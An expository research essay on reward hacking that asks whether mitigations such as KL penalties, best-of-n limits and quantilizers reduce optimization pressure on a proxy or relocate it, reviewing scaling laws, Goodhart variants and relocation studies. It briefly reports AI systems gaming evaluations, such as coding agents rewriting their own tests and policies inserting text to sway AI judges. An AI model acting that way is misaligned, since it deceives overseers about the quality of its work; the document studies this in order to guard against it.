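# Do mitigations for proxy gaming reduce optimization pressure or relocate it?

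## What does it mean to reduce or relocate optimization pressure on a proxy?

Proxy gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, occurs when an AI system earns a high score in ways that do not serve the score's purpose. The problem is common because developers can seldom write down what people want from a summary or a piece of advice in a form that a computer can check. So they train the system on a score that can be computed, such as the ratings of another neural network. This score is the *proxy reward*, and it only approximates the *true reward*, which is what people want. Proxy gaming is an instance of Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

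*Optimization pressure* is the strength with which training or selection favours outputs that have a high proxy reward. Researchers often propose five remedies for its side effects. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the top one. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the system moves away from a trusted starting point. An ensemble scores each output with several reward models. Uncertainty-aware rewards lower an output's score when that score is unreliable. A learned world model predicts an action's consequences so that developers can score them. Any of these might weaken the pressure toward the proxy's errors, or might leave it as strong as before and redirect it toward different errors.

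### A summarizer and its scorer

A summarizer will serve as the running example, of the kind that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues built in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The team, at OpenAI, started from a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries of Reddit posts. Such a model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Because later optimization departs from this particular policy, it is the *reference policy*. Hired labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post and picked the better one. From these choices the team trained a *reward model*, a network that reads a post and a summary and returns a single number r. For each pair the training loss was

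−log σ( r(preferred summary) − r(other summary) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the preferred summary's score pulls ahead. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the policy over many rounds: write a summary, score it, make high-scoring summaries more likely. The whole procedure is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

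*Best-of-n* uses the same reward model without training the policy further. The reference policy writes n summaries of a post, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward.

Now suppose that the reward model scores longer summaries slightly too high. Something like this happened to Stiennon and colleagues, whose models learned to write longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered people's preference for these summaries over human-written ones by about 5%, to roughly 65%. Three years later, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that rewarding length alone reproduced most of the gains that RLHF delivered over imitation at the time. They traced the bias mainly to the reward models.

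Measuring the damage requires some access to the true reward, and human judgment is expensive and not very consistent. Researchers on the summarization project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. Its scores are the *gold reward*. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, so they could compute both rewards for any output. They acknowledged that this set-up leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what those people want.

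### How far selection moves a policy

Take one summary and ask how many times more likely it is under the new policy than under the reference policy. That number is its *density ratio*. The *KL divergence* averages the logarithm of the density ratio over the outputs of the new policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / π_ref(y) ].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A policy that doubles the probability of half the outputs and never produces the other half has moved log 2 nats, or about 0.7.

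For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank all the summaries the reference policy might write by proxy reward, and let u be a summary's place in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the density ratio there, so no summary becomes more than n times as likely as before. The average of log u under the new density is −1/n, and hence

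KL = log n + (n−1)·(−1/n) = log n − (n−1)/n.

This gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. Making 1,000 draws instead of 16 takes over sixty times as much computation and adds about four nats.

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. At most, best-of-n can always pick the better output, a move of 0.7 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when the same output rarely appears twice among the n draws.

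KL divergence also depends on direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − log n on the divergence from the reference policy to the best-of-n policy, or about 992 nats for n = 1,000. This reverse direction gives heavy weight to the poor summaries that the new policy has stopped writing, which hardly affect the divergence in the usual direction.

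### Four ways a proxy and its goal come apart

The summarizer's length error can do damage in several ways. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

**Regressional.** Selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Write V for a summary's true reward, X for the reward model's error and U = V + X for the proxy reward. Take V and X to be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero over the reference policy's summaries. The expected value of V for a given U then lies on a straight line through the origin, and the slope of that line is

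Cov(V, U) / Var(U) = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)),

because independence makes the covariance of V with V + X equal to Var(V) and lets the two variances add. The slope is the share of a proxy gain that is real. If the variances are equal, the share is one half: a summary that scores two points above average is, in expectation, one point better and one point luckier.

Gao and colleagues proved this formula, along with an approximate version for a small, bounded error. The share does not depend on how hard one selects, so in this model more proxy reward always brings more true reward. Noise of this kind therefore cannot fully explain their results, in which gold reward rose and then fell.

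*Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional effect seems the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correct discount. The discount makes the forecast more accurate but may not change the choice. Halving every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the system picks the same summary. A discount changes the pick only if the reward model is less reliable for some summaries than for others.

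**Extremal** Goodhart occurs when strong selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The human summaries in the Reddit data had between 24 and 48 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Within that range an extra clause may well add information, and a reward model might learn from this that longer is better. At 300 tokens the extra clauses would be padding. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the learned relationship was a simplification that was good enough only within the range of the data from cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Gao and colleagues expected extremal effects to be the main reason their gold reward fell.

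**Causal.** Length and quality may be correlated only because informative writers have more to say. If so, padding a summary increases its length without making it more informative. The strict definition requires an intervention, so training that changes how the policy writes can produce this effect, but best-of-n cannot, because it only chooses among finished summaries. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely, for any feature that correlates with quality but does not raise quality when selected for.

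In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. The usual example, possibly a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In 2022 Gao and colleagues set this effect aside because their models were too weak for adversarial strategies. That exclusion is harder to justify now. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026), a survey, describes coding agents that rewrite the tests meant to check them, and policies that insert text in their answers to sway an AI judge.

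### What a mitigation can do to the pressure

This report proposes separating three outcomes: less selection, more true reward for the same amount of selection, and relocation. The closest published taxonomy, in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), sorts fixes to a reward model by whether true reward rises and whether features other than the target shift. It leaves out how far the policy has moved, which matters for separating the first two outcomes.

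Suppose the summarizer's error has two independent parts, one from length and one from a confident tone, each with half the variance of the true reward. The table gives the expected result of best-of-n under the same normality assumptions as before, measured in standard deviations of true reward among the reference policy's summaries.

| Setting | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain | True gain | Part of the proxy gain due to confident tone |
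|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000, original reward model | 5.9 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Best-of-16, original reward model | 1.8 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-16, length error removed | 1.8 | 2.16 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Going from 1,000 draws to 16 is *less selection*. It lowers the proxy reward reached and the divergence, but does not change the true reward at each divergence. Experiments should plot the *gold-KL frontier*, the highest gold reward reached at each KL divergence from the reference policy. A mitigation that only reduces selection lowers the proxy reward reached without changing this frontier. It can still help if the policy has gone past the point where true reward peaks, because stopping sooner then gives a better summarizer, even with the same reward model.

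Removing the length error while keeping 16 draws raises the true reward from 1.25 to 1.44 at the same divergence of 1.8 nats. The proxy gain falls here too, from 2.50 to 2.16, so a lower proxy reward is not enough to show that there is less selection. One also has to check the frontier of true reward against divergence.

Frontiers can be compared only within one optimization method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimization. They found the same for overoptimization, when the proxy reward still rises while the true reward falls. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either reward, and some small, targeted changes affect behaviour a great deal.

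Wang and colleagues argue that limiting optimization pressure and repairing the reward cannot replace each other, because weaker optimization does not fix an unreliable reward and a reshaped reward still fails under excessive optimization. This is a judgment drawn from the literature, not an experimental result, but the table is consistent with the claim about weaker optimization. Cutting the number of draws leaves the real share of the proxy gain at one half, while removing the length error raises it to two thirds. The claim about reshaped rewards depends on extremal effects, which the normal model leaves out.

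The last column shows *relocation*. With the length error gone, confident tone accounts for 0.72 of the gain instead of 0.62, because 16 draws impose the same amount of selection as before with fewer features left to select for. The observable sign of relocation is a feature of the output that becomes newly exaggerated after the fix. The trade is a good one in this example because true reward also rose, so relocation can occur alongside a higher frontier. Lamparth and colleagues call the combination of relocation and higher true reward "contaminated success."

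A KL penalty behaves differently from selecting the best of a fixed number of draws. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(proxy reward / β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If length and tone are independent, deleting the length term from the proxy reward leaves the tone of the outputs unchanged. At a fixed β, pressure can move from one feature to another only if the features are linked.

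Penalizing one property of a model's output can change others. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of fixed strength and a reward deduction for every token. As they raised the deduction, mean response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41 on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did not change on the multiple-choice test MMLU. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without the deduction left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their starting levels, so the deduction caused the shift. The proposed explanation is that the deduction discourages hedging, since phrases that express doubt add words, and reward models tend to score them lower anyway.

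This result comes from one policy and one reward model, with four random seeds per setting, and the rise in confidence is modest. Some of the lost accuracy might come from having less room to answer. Still, the link has independent support. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models and found that their accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer came with an expression of uncertainty.

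The same tests also revealed a fix that went too far. The team lengthened correct answers to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477. An older reward model gave the long versions higher scores. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, gave them lower scores and could rank a concise wrong answer above a correct one. Lamparth and colleagues would call this overcorrection if no other feature shifted. Here it counts as relocation, because selection that once favoured padding now favours brevity, sometimes over correctness.

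*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect relocation. It models an AI system that divides a fixed budget of effort among many qualities but is evaluated on only some of them. The unevaluated qualities get less effort than people would want, and the paper describes a "whack-a-mole" pattern in which each patch brings new gaming somewhere else. In the model, rewarding one more quality draws effort away from the others. But the fixed budget and the incomplete evaluation are assumptions, and most of the conclusion follows directly from them. The model does not establish that a patch's losses are as large as its gains.

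Relocation is also hard to detect with the usual tests, which check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of prompts and responses. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a successful fix from relocation or overcorrection, even if the true reward of every response in it is known. Their proof builds four cases that look identical on the test set and differ only in the reference policy. After optimization, the same repaired reward model produces a clean success in one case, a contaminated success in another, relocation in a third and overcorrection in the fourth. They also surveyed 30 published mitigation studies and found none with the measurements needed to certify a clean success.

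Researchers can detect relocation by optimizing against the repaired reward model, using best-of-n or a short training run, and examining the outputs. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness, with two or more reference policies. This check can rule out relocation only to the features researchers measure.

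## What happens when a proxy is optimized without any limit?

Judging a mitigation requires knowing what happens without it. Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this in 2022. Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. In each pair of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold reward as better, so the labels had none of the inconsistency of human ones. They set aside a tenth of the 100,000 comparisons to test the proxies.

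The policies were GPT-3 models, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, that had learned to follow instructions by imitating human examples. The team optimized them against each proxy using best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of runs, so nothing in the reward kept the policy near its starting point. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version, which slows the drift but doesn't stop it. With both methods, the proxy reward kept climbing while the gold reward rose and then fell.

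### The two fitted curves

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy. The gold reward, measured from the starting policy's average, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

R(d) = d(α − βd)  (best-of-n)

R(d) = d(α − β log d)  (reinforcement learning)

The constants α and β take different values in the two formulas.

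The square root appears because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when a policy changes only a little. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, showed that if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K nats gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This bound is lowest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which has the same square-root scaling. A policy that reaches this limit must therefore quadruple its divergence to double its gain.

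In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial slope of the gold reward curve, and β sets how quickly the curve bends down. The rest of its shape follows algebraically from these two parameters.

| Property | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β · exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the KL at the peak | about 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

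For instance, with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and would fall to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion draws.

Gao and colleagues linked α and β to different kinds of error. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which α falls below the slope of that rise measures the regressional effect, the part of each gain that was luck from the start. They attributed β mostly to the extremal effect.

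The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It still predicted the results well when they drew as many as 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats. They tested the reinforcement-learning formula less strictly, by checking whether curves fitted to the low-divergence part of the data predicted the rest. They derived neither formula from theory, but tried several and kept those that fitted best. The reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

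Both curves also fall without bound as d grows, which can't be literally true of best-of-n. With enough draws, best-of-n always returns the answer with the highest proxy reward among all those the reference policy could write. If p is that answer's probability under the reference policy, the divergence stops rising at −log p, as in the two-output example of Beirami and colleagues. The true reward also stops changing, and its final value is the true reward of that answer.

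### Why the gold reward falls at all

If the straight-line formula for regressional error held, gold reward could never fall as proxy reward rose. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the error violates the formula's assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect is involved.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out which errors can make best-of-n decline when the true reward is bounded. An answer with an extreme score might be very good, or it might be ordinary with a very large error. With normal error, each extra point of error is much rarer than the last, so the answer is more likely to be good, and best-of-n approaches the best possible reward. With a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially, each extra point is rarer by the same factor, and the true reward levels off above the reference policy's average. If the tails are heavier still, as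 in Student's t-distribution, each extra point is barely rarer than the last. An extreme score then carries no information about quality, and the true reward returns to the reference policy's average.

All of this assumes that the size of the error doesn't depend on the answer. If it does, even normally distributed error can make selection harmful. The answers with the most extreme scores are those whose errors vary most, so a reward model that is least reliable on the worst answers ends up selecting them. In simulations of this case, best-of-n did worse than random choice, even with a proxy that had ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly.

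### KL divergence is not a common scale of pressure

Reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence than best-of-n because the two methods change a policy differently. Best-of-n only reweights answers that the reference policy already produces, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the previous one, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

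The two methods look much alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the rewards and peaked at a higher gold reward. The extra divergence therefore did not produce a matching amount of extra exploitation.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) still describes PPO as using much more divergence than best-of-n. *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* (2026) provides more direct evidence that some divergence is wasted. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a weak KL penalty, then trained a student model to imitate this teacher. The student performed about as well on mathematics at a lower divergence, so part of the teacher's divergence had contributed nothing to performance.

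A small divergence can also accompany serious gaming. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained on legal reasoning, the logged KL rose only from 0.0009 to 0.007 between steps 15 and 45. Over the same steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 and accuracy fell from 50% to 33%. The accuracy figures come from 84 held-out questions, but a larger comparison of the model before and after training found a loss of 43 percentage points. The KL figures may be averages per token, which training software often logs. If so, the divergence for a whole answer was much larger.

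The methods also use a reward model's scores differently. Best-of-n depends only on their order, whereas reinforcement learning responds to the differences between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-n, yet can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. A budget of ten nats therefore represents a consistent amount of pressure only for one optimization method in one setting.

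### Does the downturn appear in newer systems?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Another language model checked each answer against a rubric, and the proxy reward was the weighted share of rubric items it judged the answer to satisfy. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same items as a panel but were not used in training.

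With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the proxy reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. In medicine, all three panel members rejected a growing share of the items that the checker had newly credited since the previous evaluation, 25 training steps earlier. That share rose from 39% to 65% during training. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

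Results for best-of-n are milder. Gui and colleagues replaced the gold model with verified correctness, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, for 65 combinations. Taking the best of 32 clearly lowered correctness compared with a smaller n in only four combinations, by 6 to 17 percentage points, and all four involved writing Python programs. On mathematics problems with up to 256 answers, none of four reward models showed a confirmed decline when it scored the question and answer together.

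These tests cover much less selection than Gao and colleagues applied. Thirty-two draws amount to 2.5 nats and 256 draws to 4.5, so the missing downturns could appear with more draws, and a curve that is still rising at n = 32 could be falling by n = 1,000.

### Larger reward models, more data and larger policies

A larger reward model helped in the original experiment. As the reward model grew, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, and β fell. For reinforcement learning, the team could hold α constant across all sizes, so the benefit came from a slower decline later in optimization rather than a faster initial rise.

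Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that larger judges still help with newer models. They trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, with other Qwen3 models as judges. The policy wrote two stories, a judge picked one, and training made the chosen story more likely. A fixed 32-billion-parameter gold judge then rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into ratings. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge that gave only a verdict was the largest tested, with 14 billion parameters. Among judges that reasoned before their verdict, the 8-billion model did slightly better than the 14-billion one.

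Gao and colleagues also found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance, whatever their size. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold reward, but repeating the same comparisons four times did not. They could not find a clean scaling law for the amount of data, but Aouad and colleagues later found that the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fit the peak gold reward well.

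One might also collect fresh labels as the policy changes. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k, with a new reward model every time. If α and β stay constant and the distances add up, the formula for reinforcement learning gives

k · (d/k) · (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The new term, βd log k, reduces the loss associated with β but not the loss associated with α. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested iterated RLHF with small models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, especially when each reward model learned from all the labels collected so far. For most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

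The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. Mahmoud and colleagues also saw little effect of size. With policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited items started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

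Raychev and colleagues got a different result with judges that reasoned first. Their 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one around step 320, while smaller policies were still near their best at the end, around step 460. The 2022 result compared policies at equal divergence, and a larger policy may move further in each step, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Still, a stopping point chosen on a small policy may come too late for a large one.

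Gao and colleagues also guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak support for this. The story-writing experiments provide evidence against it. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed test set, but verdict-only judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. An earlier version of one reasoning judge, with 79.2% accuracy, also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

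### One model as the truth for another

Almost all these results depend on a gold model that has errors of its own. Gao and colleagues printed best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. At n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, so the extra selection improved the answer by the experiment's own measure.

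The gold and proxy reward models may also share errors, especially when they come from the same model family. Gao and colleagues gave correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human judges. A flaw that both models reward doesn't show up in the gap between their scores, so the measured amount of gaming would be too low.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) argues in partial defence that a judge with a fixed bias shifts its whole curve up or down, which cannot make gold reward fall while proxy reward rises. The direction of the two curves is therefore better evidence than the distance between them. But the argument doesn't cover a bias that changes with the policy, and there is good reason to expect one. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on human stories, where it agreed with readers' votes 79% of the time, and then applied it to stories from heavily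 optimized policies. When one policy reached its peak gold rating, 94% of its stories had the same opening line.

A different, larger Qwen3 model also compared stories from policies trained by the two kinds of judge. It chose the story from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking.

Using a panel of models from several companies reduces the dependence on one model's preferences, but the results still depend on the instructions the panel receives. Mahmoud and colleagues trained another medical policy with a stronger checker, which agreed with their panel on 92% of rubric items. When the three panel models compared answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They rated the trained policy's answers as more complete, but less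 accurate, less relevant and far more long-winded.

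## Does a quantilizer limit the harm from a bad proxy?

Best-of-n always returns the top-scoring answer, and a very high score is often a sign that the reward model has made a mistake. A quantilizer uses the same ranking but picks at random from the upper part. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this design in *Quantilizers* (2016). The motivating example was an AI system that tries to make money on the stock market and ignores the risk of causing a crash because its objective doesn't include crashes. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

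To build one, choose a fraction q between 0 and 1. Rank everything the reference policy might produce by proxy reward, keep the top-ranked outputs that together make up a fraction q of its probability, and draw from them in the reference policy's own proportions:

π_q(y) = π_ref(y) / q if y is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise.

An output that straddles the boundary gets whatever probability is left. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the outputs that the reference policy can produce. To run the summarizer at q = 0.1, one could sample many summaries of a post, note the score that only a tenth of them beat, and then keep sampling until a new summary beats that score. This takes 1/q attempts on average, or ten in this case, so a very small q takes a lot of compute.

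### The cap on harm

No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Let c(y) be the harm that an output does and the proxy ignores, where c is never negative. Then

E_q[c] = Σ π_q(y) c(y) ≤ Σ (π_ref(y)/q) c(y) = (1/q) · E_ref[c].

A 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected harm of the reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. To keep expected harm low, developers only need a reference policy that does little harm on average, even if they don't know what the harm is or which outputs cause it.

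Suppose that one in 100,000 of the reference policy's summaries falsely accuses somebody of a crime, and that the reward model ranks this summary first. A maximizer writes it every time, while a 0.01-quantilizer writes it one time in 1,000 on average. If the accusation does 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm per summary is 0.01 units for the reference policy, 1 for the quantilizer and 1,000 for the maximizer.

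Best-of-n also makes no output more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer therefore have the same worst case, but the quantilizer has a higher expected score. In the normal model of the summarizer, a quantilizer with q = 1/16 has a proxy gain of 2.78, against 2.50 for best-of-16. A quantilizer limits how much more likely selection can make any one output, but it doesn't repair the proxy, since half of the gain is real in both cases.

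Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal when a policy must never do more than 1/q times the expected harm of the reference policy, whatever the harm function is. The harm function could be 1 for any single output and 0 for all others, so no output may become more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. To maximize expected proxy reward within these limits, a policy raises the highest-scoring output to its limit, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1, which makes it a quantilizer. Developers who know something about which outputs are harmful can do better, for instance by setting a stricter limit on summaries that name private individuals.

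The cap also gives a guarantee on the true reward. Suppose that the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates it by at most k on average across the reference policy's outputs. The overstatement then plays the part of the harm, so

E_q[true reward] ≥ E_q[proxy reward] − k/q.

The table works this out for k = 0.02, with a normally distributed proxy reward that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

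| q | Expected proxy reward | Largest possible overstatement (k/q) | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.20 | 1.55 |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 0.40 | 1.66 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 20.00 | −16.63 |

As q shrinks, the proxy reward grows slowly but the possible overstatement grows in proportion to 1/q, so the guarantee is best near q = 0.05. These worst-case figures assume that all of the proxy's overstatement falls on the outputs with the highest proxy reward.

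### Is this just an optimizer with a small output?

A quantilizer keeps only a fraction q of the reference distribution, so one can measure its selection as −log₂ q bits, which is about 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. Gillen (2023), in *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, points out that this agrees with earlier definitions of optimization power, which count how many times a search has halved the set of options.

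According to one argument, quantilizers are nothing new, because a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ scores about as well on any goal as a perfect optimizer limited to n bits of output, give or take a constant number of bits.

If the reference distribution gives each n-bit strategy a probability of at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾, for some constant c, then a quantilizer with q = 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᶜ⁾ must pick the best n-bit strategy or one that scores at least as well. The best n-bit strategy has a probability of at least q, so nothing that scores lower can be in the top q fraction of the distribution.

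The restricted optimizer can match the quantilizer because at least one strategy in the top fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the reference distribution almost certainly has a short description. A pseudo-random generator can produce a fixed list of strategies sampled from that distribution. About one in every 2ⁿ entries is in the top fraction, so one almost certainly appears within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries. Specifying that strategy takes n bits plus a constant for its position on the list, and another constant to describe the generator.

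AI safety researchers had already considered confining a powerful system to a narrow output channel, and many were not satisfied with it as a safeguard. The objection is that if quantilizing amounts to the same thing, they should not be satisfied with quantilizing either.

However, equivalent scores do not guarantee the same limit on harm. An optimizer with a fixed list returns the same entry every time. If that entry is the false accusation, every run does the full 1,000 units of harm, and the 2ⁿ cap does not apply. Drawing a fresh list for each decision restores the cap, because the procedure is then best-of-n with about 2ⁿ draws. The cap also does not apply to a narrow channel if its short messages can stand for arbitrary programs that no trusted policy would have written.

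A quantilizer does reduce optimization pressure, though the idea is largely an old one. Taylor added the random draw from a trusted distribution, which provides the guarantee. But the cap applies equally to good outputs. If the reference policy would write a brilliant summary once in a billion attempts, a 0.01-quantilizer writes it at most once in ten million.

### Rare errors and common ones

If the reference policy makes an error with probability ε, a quantilizer makes it with probability at most ε/q. This is a strong limit when the error is much rarer than q, and no limit when ε is as large as q. A summarizer at q = 0.05 could make every summary long and confident if a twentieth of the reference summaries already are. The bound therefore helps most against extremal errors, which occur in outputs the reference policy rarely produces. It does little against the common biases that made up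 most of the earlier examples, and if developers remove one of these from the reward model, a quantilizer can still favour another as much as before.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) contains a model with five possible outputs, few enough to check both cases by hand. The paper doesn't use the model to test quantilizers, but it gives all the numbers needed.

| Output | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
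|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The reference policy has an average true reward of 0.31. Proxy A is roughly accurate for the common outputs and very inaccurate for the two rare ones. With q = 0.5, the quantilizer removes only the worthless output a, which raises the average to 0.62. With q = 0.2, it also removes b, and the average rises to 0.79. But with q = 0.04, only d and e remain, and the average drops to 0.36. With q = 0.005, only e remains, and the average is 0.10. Best-of-n peaks in this model at about 0.68, with eight draws, then falls toward 0.10 as the number of draws grows.

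A quantilizer therefore admits too many mediocre outputs if q is too large, and keeps only outputs that the proxy overrates if q is too small. An alternative design picks among all outputs whose score is within some percentage of the maximum. This excludes the mediocre outputs but is more likely to leave only overrated ones. With a margin of 10%, it keeps only d and e here and earns 0.36.

Proxy B's one serious mistake is ranking the most common output, *a*, first. Since *a* makes up half of what the reference policy writes, any quantilizer with q at or below 0.5 produces *a* every time and earns nothing, which is worse than not selecting at all.

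The cap also depends on how harmful the reference policy is. MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For example, a reference policy's actions might cause a disaster of size 1,000 once in 1,000 times and an equally large benefit just as often, so that the two cancel out on average. A 0.01-quantilizer could cause the disaster 100 times as often, for an expected loss of 100, with no guarantee that the benefit would also become more common.

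A related worry is that a system designed to seek only a good enough result might build a maximizer, since maximizers are effective at producing such results. MIRI argues that a quantilizer will avoid this if building a maximizer is very unlikely under its reference distribution. This protection comes from the same ε/q limit, so it weakens if the people whose behaviour the system imitates often hand work to powerful optimizers. Gillen accepts that a quantilizer may sometimes build a maximizer or turn itself into one, and suggests also penalizing plans that gain much more power than expected.

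### Many small decisions

The cap of 1/q applies to each decision separately, so the caps multiply over a sequence of decisions. If a system makes ten decisions and quantilizes each at q = 0.1, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. A sequence that the reference policy would produce once in ten billion attempts could then happen every time. Language models write one token at a time, so quantilizing each token of a 40-token summary at q = 0.5 can make a particular summary up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, times as likely.

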